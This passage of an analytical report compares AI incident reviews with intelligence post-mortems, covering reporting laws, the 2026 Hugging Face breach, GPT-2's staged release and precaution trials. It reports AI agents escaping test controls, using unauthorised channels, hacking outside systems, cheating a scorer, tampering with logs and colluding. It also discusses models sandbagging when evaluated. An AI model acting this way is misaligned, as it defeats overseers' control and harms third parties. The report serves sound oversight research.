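| New York, final version of 2026 | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |

There are reasons to keep the definitions narrow. Companies and regulators have limited staff, and agents constantly do small things nobody requested. "Evidence of an increased risk" is also a matter of judgement, while a death usually isn't. A duty to report needless restrictions would be even harder to write, because nobody knows at the time which restrictions are needless.

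Both state laws also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are due whether or not anything has gone wrong, so an official could later compare them with events, though neither law requires this. California must publish anonymised totals of reported incidents every year from 2027, and New York from 2028, but these will cover only critical safety incidents.

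Public databases have looser criteria than the laws. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers edit, accepts alleged harms and "near harm" events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes incidents from hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Its monitor gathers both from news articles. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and notes that by July 2025 there was still no consensus definition. Near misses can therefore enter these collections, but mostly if a journalist hears of them. A restriction that turned out to be unnecessary is neither a harm nor a near miss, so it doesn't qualify under any of these criteria.

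### Records of going ahead and of holding back

The European code does require one kind of record that intelligence reviewers would like to have. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must write a report for the EU's AI Office explaining why the risks are acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. Because this forecast is written before the outcome, reviewers could score it later if the developer expressed the risk as a probability. But the code also allows labels such as "moderate", which are about as hard to score as Kent's "serious possibility".

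This part of the report is headed "Reasons for proceeding", and no corresponding part covers reasons to hold back. A developer that finds the risks unacceptable must add safeguards and repeat its assessment before going ahead. If it abandons the model, the report never falls due. The developer must still document its key decisions and give the documentation to the AI Office on request, so some record of the decision should exist. But nobody has to compare that decision later with how dangerous the model really was.

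That comparison would also be useful for another part of the code, which requires developers to leave a safety margin that takes account of, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If a company checks only the assessments that found too little risk, it will keep widening the margin and won't learn whether other assessments found too much.

### Reviews of the Hugging Face breach

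In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They communicated through unauthorised channels, got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, and entered outside systems.

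On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident. It later named the outside organisations helping it, including METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On July 30 Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Two long reports on the Hugging Face breach followed on August 26.

| Review | Trigger | Reviewers | Period examined | Main finding |
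|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's technical report | The breach | OpenAI | Back to May 2026 | Both security and alignment had failed, and OpenAI had missed warning signs |
| METR and Redwood's report | The breach | Three outside researchers | July 7–13, or from June 26 | Agents cheated on a test and worked together for days to make the cheating count |
| Anthropic's disclosure | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic | Tests going back to April 2026 | Its models broke in during tests that it had misconfigured |

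All three followed harm to someone outside the company. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's and concerned events up to three months old. OpenAI's trouble plausibly led Anthropic to search its old records, but the dates alone can't show that.

The outside review was limited in time and scope. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They also state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7–13. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) also says that OpenAI defined that period, though the web version by Wijk and colleagues gives the dates as June 26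 to July 13.

Both periods start too late to cover how the behaviour began. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months before the breach. OpenAI concluded that alignment, by which it means how well a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions, had failed as much as security had. The company may well be right about May, but the finding rests on its own account. Holland found that the conclusions of four reviews of the Cuban missile crisis depended on who wrote them, which is a reason for a second team to examine May and June.

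Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The case sounds like Pearl Harbor, where investigators who knew the outcome could easily pick out the warning signs. To judge how clear the signs were at OpenAI, a reviewer would want to know how many similar alerts the company received in those weeks and how many came to nothing.

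Hindsight bias is a weaker defence here than it was for the analysts of 1941, though. The intercepted request for ship positions at Pearl Harbor had innocent explanations, but an agent that has left its test environment has already done something its developers meant to prevent, so that was a fault in May regardless of what happened in July. Hindsight can still distort the further claim that OpenAI should have expected an attack on another company. One of the outside investigators wrote a post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Because hindsight bias makes past events seem more predictable than they were, an expert's admission of surprise afterwards is fairly good evidence that the attack was hard to foresee.

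A heading in OpenAI's (2026) technical report says that the guardrails in its public products "would have detected" the incident as unsafe. This is more testable than most claims that start from an outcome, because someone can run the guardrails on the stored records. But a detector that flags everything would also have detected the incident. Suppose, with invented figures, that the guardrails flag 1 in 200 harmless runs and that researchers make 100,000 runs a month. The alert about Hugging Face would then arrive alongside about 500 false alarms that month.

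OpenAI's plan of action includes more network protection, more monitoring and alerting, and a more centralised response to incidents. These are sensible steps after a breach. However, OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others, and more alerts help only with the missed signs. If most of the alerts are false, they could make OpenAI less likely to act on the real ones, through the cry-wolf effect.

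Judging by their wording, the new laws might have required a report. Nobody seems to have been killed or injured, so only the fourth of California's categories could apply. Greenblatt writes that the agents tried to trick the test's scorer into accepting their cheating and to tamper with logs. The exception for tests that elicit deception might not apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking ability. The behaviour would still have to demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a lawyer could argue either way. New York's original text fits the incident more easily, because the agents acted autonomously and important controls failed.

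### Counting the worst incidents

METR wants companies to take a more systematic approach by tracking incidents and investigating the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has already recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading companies did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test or fabricated a result.

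The 44 cases show that the Hugging Face breach wasn't unique. Like any list of failures, though, they don't show how often such things happen or whether a feature they share is also common in runs that went well. Choosing the worst incidents for in-depth study is reasonable when investigators are scarce, but it means selecting runs by outcome twice, first for the list and then for the shortlist.

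A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the restrictive terms on which OpenAI had given the investigators access. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and suggested a law requiring this for incidents above a set level of severity. Fixing the level in advance would at least stop companies and politicians from deciding case by case whether to allow an independent investigation, as Israel's government has done since October 2023. The law would work better if it also counted what could have happened, as near-miss reports do in aviation.

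METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This access matters more than the choice of cases, because it would let investigators see what the models do when nothing goes wrong.

In an August 2026 report, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With that many runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. If the institute had described only those 10 runs, readers would know that such actions happen, but not whether they happen in one run in 12 or one in 10,000.

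A rate also makes it possible to test a remedy. If a new safeguard halved the rate from 8% to 4%, an evaluator would need about 550 runs with the safeguard and 550 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Betts's claim that intelligence reforms bring only marginal improvements is harder to test than the same claim about AI safeguards would be, largely because nobody can arrange hundreds of crises with and without a reform.

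The European code already requires developers to include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test in their reports, and the AI Office can ask for more. At the rate the UK institute found, a random sample of five would contain at least one unsanctioned action only about 35% of the time. The AI Office would need about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Even within the Hugging Face breach, investigators could compare agents that joined the attack with agents that didn't, to see what differed in their instructions or in the messages they had read. Greenblatt says about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the unauthorised channel, and the LessWrong reader quotes a passage about one agent that called the plan malicious and decided not to take part. After a surprise attack, investigators usually have only one government's decision to study and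 nothing to compare it with.

### Was the precaution necessary?

At least one AI developer has reviewed whether its own restriction was necessary, a clear exception to the pattern of reviewing only misses. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated text, and held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce false or abusive material. It promised to discuss the decision publicly in six months. In August it published a follow-up report and a larger version, and in November it released the full model, writing that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

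OpenAI set the date of this review before anyone knew how things would turn out, so the review didn't depend on a disaster. But the company was judging its own decision, and a lack of misuse while the full GPT-2 model was withheld is weak evidence of what people would have done with it. Two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August 2019. The lack of visible misuse after that is better evidence that the fear was exaggerated, though GPT-2's text was hard to detect reliably, so some misuse could have gone unnoticed.

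People now often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. Far more capable text generators have since gone on sale, and knowing this makes OpenAI's caution in 2019 look sillier than it was. A fair reviewer would ask what OpenAI could have known in February 2019, when nobody had released a text generator of that quality.

Later precautions have received less follow-up. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make dangerous weapons, though it had not established this. Two months later OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a "High" rating for biological capability as a precaution, while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence. Neither company appears to have published a later study of whether its decision was necessary. One likely reason, again an inference, is that newer models arrived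 within months, and the companies had to make decisions about those that did not depend on whether the earlier precautions had been needed.

A randomised trial published in 2026 is a partial check on such ratings. In the summer of 2025, researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biology tasks with either AI models or only the internet. The main measure was how many completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

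This is a much better test than waiting for someone to misuse a model, since the researchers chose the question in advance and would have learned something from either result. But the trial doesn't show that the precautions of 2025 were wrong, because so few people finished that it would have detected a doubling of the success rate only about a quarter of the time. People with AI models did better than the others on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, a moderate disadvantage, to 2.62, a large benefit.

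A rough calculation shows how far the main result should change someone's mind. Suppose an official had thought there was a 20% chance that AI models double a novice's success rate, and an 80% chance that they make no difference. Nine people finished, four with AI and five without. The probability of that split is about 10% if the models double the rate and about 24% if they make no difference, so the official's 20% should fall to about 9%. If a restriction is worthwhile only when the models do double the rate, then by the threshold rule it made sense before the trial if a miss does more than 4 times as much harm as a false alarm. After the trial, it makes sense if a miss does more than about 10 times as much. For biological weapons, many people would think the ratio far higher.

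The trial also covered only novices using mid-2025 models, so it can't show whether those models helped trained biologists or whether more capable models help novices now. A company that restricted a model in May 2025 could not have known a result published in 2026, so judging its decision bad because of this trial is outcome bias.

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach, and in September it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. If no similar breach happens for a year, some people will say these precautions worked and others that they were unnecessary, as with the Western warnings about Poland in 1980. Researchers can study the Soviet invasion that never happened only through archives, but outside evaluators could test GPT-6.1 Astra for as long as OpenAI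 keeps it. They could run it in copies of the environments where it would have been used and report how often it exceeds its limits. No one appears to have published such a test.

### How far the likeness to intelligence goes

People who write about AI incidents more often compare them with air crashes than with surprise attacks. The comparison with intelligence post-mortems is an inference from how the laws define an incident and which events companies have reviewed so far. The two are similar in which cases get reviewed, but much less so in what reviewers could find out.

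An intelligence post-mortem depends on what people remember and what they happened to write down. AI agents leave logs, so a reviewer can read what an agent did and often much of its written reasoning. The logs remove one source of hindsight bias, misremembered forecasts, but reviewers can still pick out the lines that point to the outcome, and more than a thousand agents will produce many such lines. The logs also don't record what people believed, so reviewers still have to ask OpenAI's staff how worried they were in June, unless the staff wrote it down.

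Rerunning a test also gives limited evidence. The European code's definition of deception includes a model detecting that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforming. A model might behave well in a reconstruction of the Hugging Face tests because it recognises the reconstruction. Such behaviour would mislead investigators much as an adversary's planted evidence does, and it would hide dangers more often than exaggerate them.

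Companies can measure false alarms more easily than intelligence agencies can, at least for filters that block individual requests. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters that look for attempts to get around its safeguards. On artificial prompts, the filters cut the share of successful attempts from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of ordinary conversations, they raised the share that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance. If that estimate is right and one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt (an invented figure), then in 10 million conversations the filters would stop about 82 attempts and refuse about 38,000 harmless requests, or about 470 for each attempt stopped. A company can then debate whether stopping those attempts justifies the refusals, which an agency cannot do when nobody can establish whether a warning was true.

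These figures measure the filter's errors. They don't show whether the company was right to think the model needed a filter. To find that out, somebody has to study the model without the filter, as the biology trial tried to do for AI models in general.

The argument that AI incident reviews resemble intelligence post-mortems rests mainly on which events get attention. The breach at Hugging Face led to two reports totaling 128 pages within about six weeks. The "High" rating of the ChatGPT agent led to no comparable review. Current reporting laws will tend to reinforce this difference because they require reports of harm but almost nothing about precautions. Much of the evidence on precautions already exists in companies' files, so the gap comes more from a lack of obligation and interest than from a lack of information.

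AI developers also have a commercial reason to restrict their models too little, unlike intelligence managers, who have a reason to warn too readily. A developer that withholds a safe model soon loses revenue, while much of the harm from releasing a dangerous one falls on other people. If a miss does 9 times as much harm as a false alarm, restricting a model makes sense when the chance of serious harm is above 10%. A company that counts all the harm from a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a miss would restrict its model only above about 53%.

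On those assumptions, reviews that look only at misses would push developers towards the right threshold, whereas similar reviews push an intelligence agency past it. The share of the harm that companies take into account is unknown, and it may be far more than a tenth after a breach as public as the one at Hugging Face. A regulator who reads only incident reports is in a different position, because she is held responsible for misses but doesn't bear the burden of false alarms.
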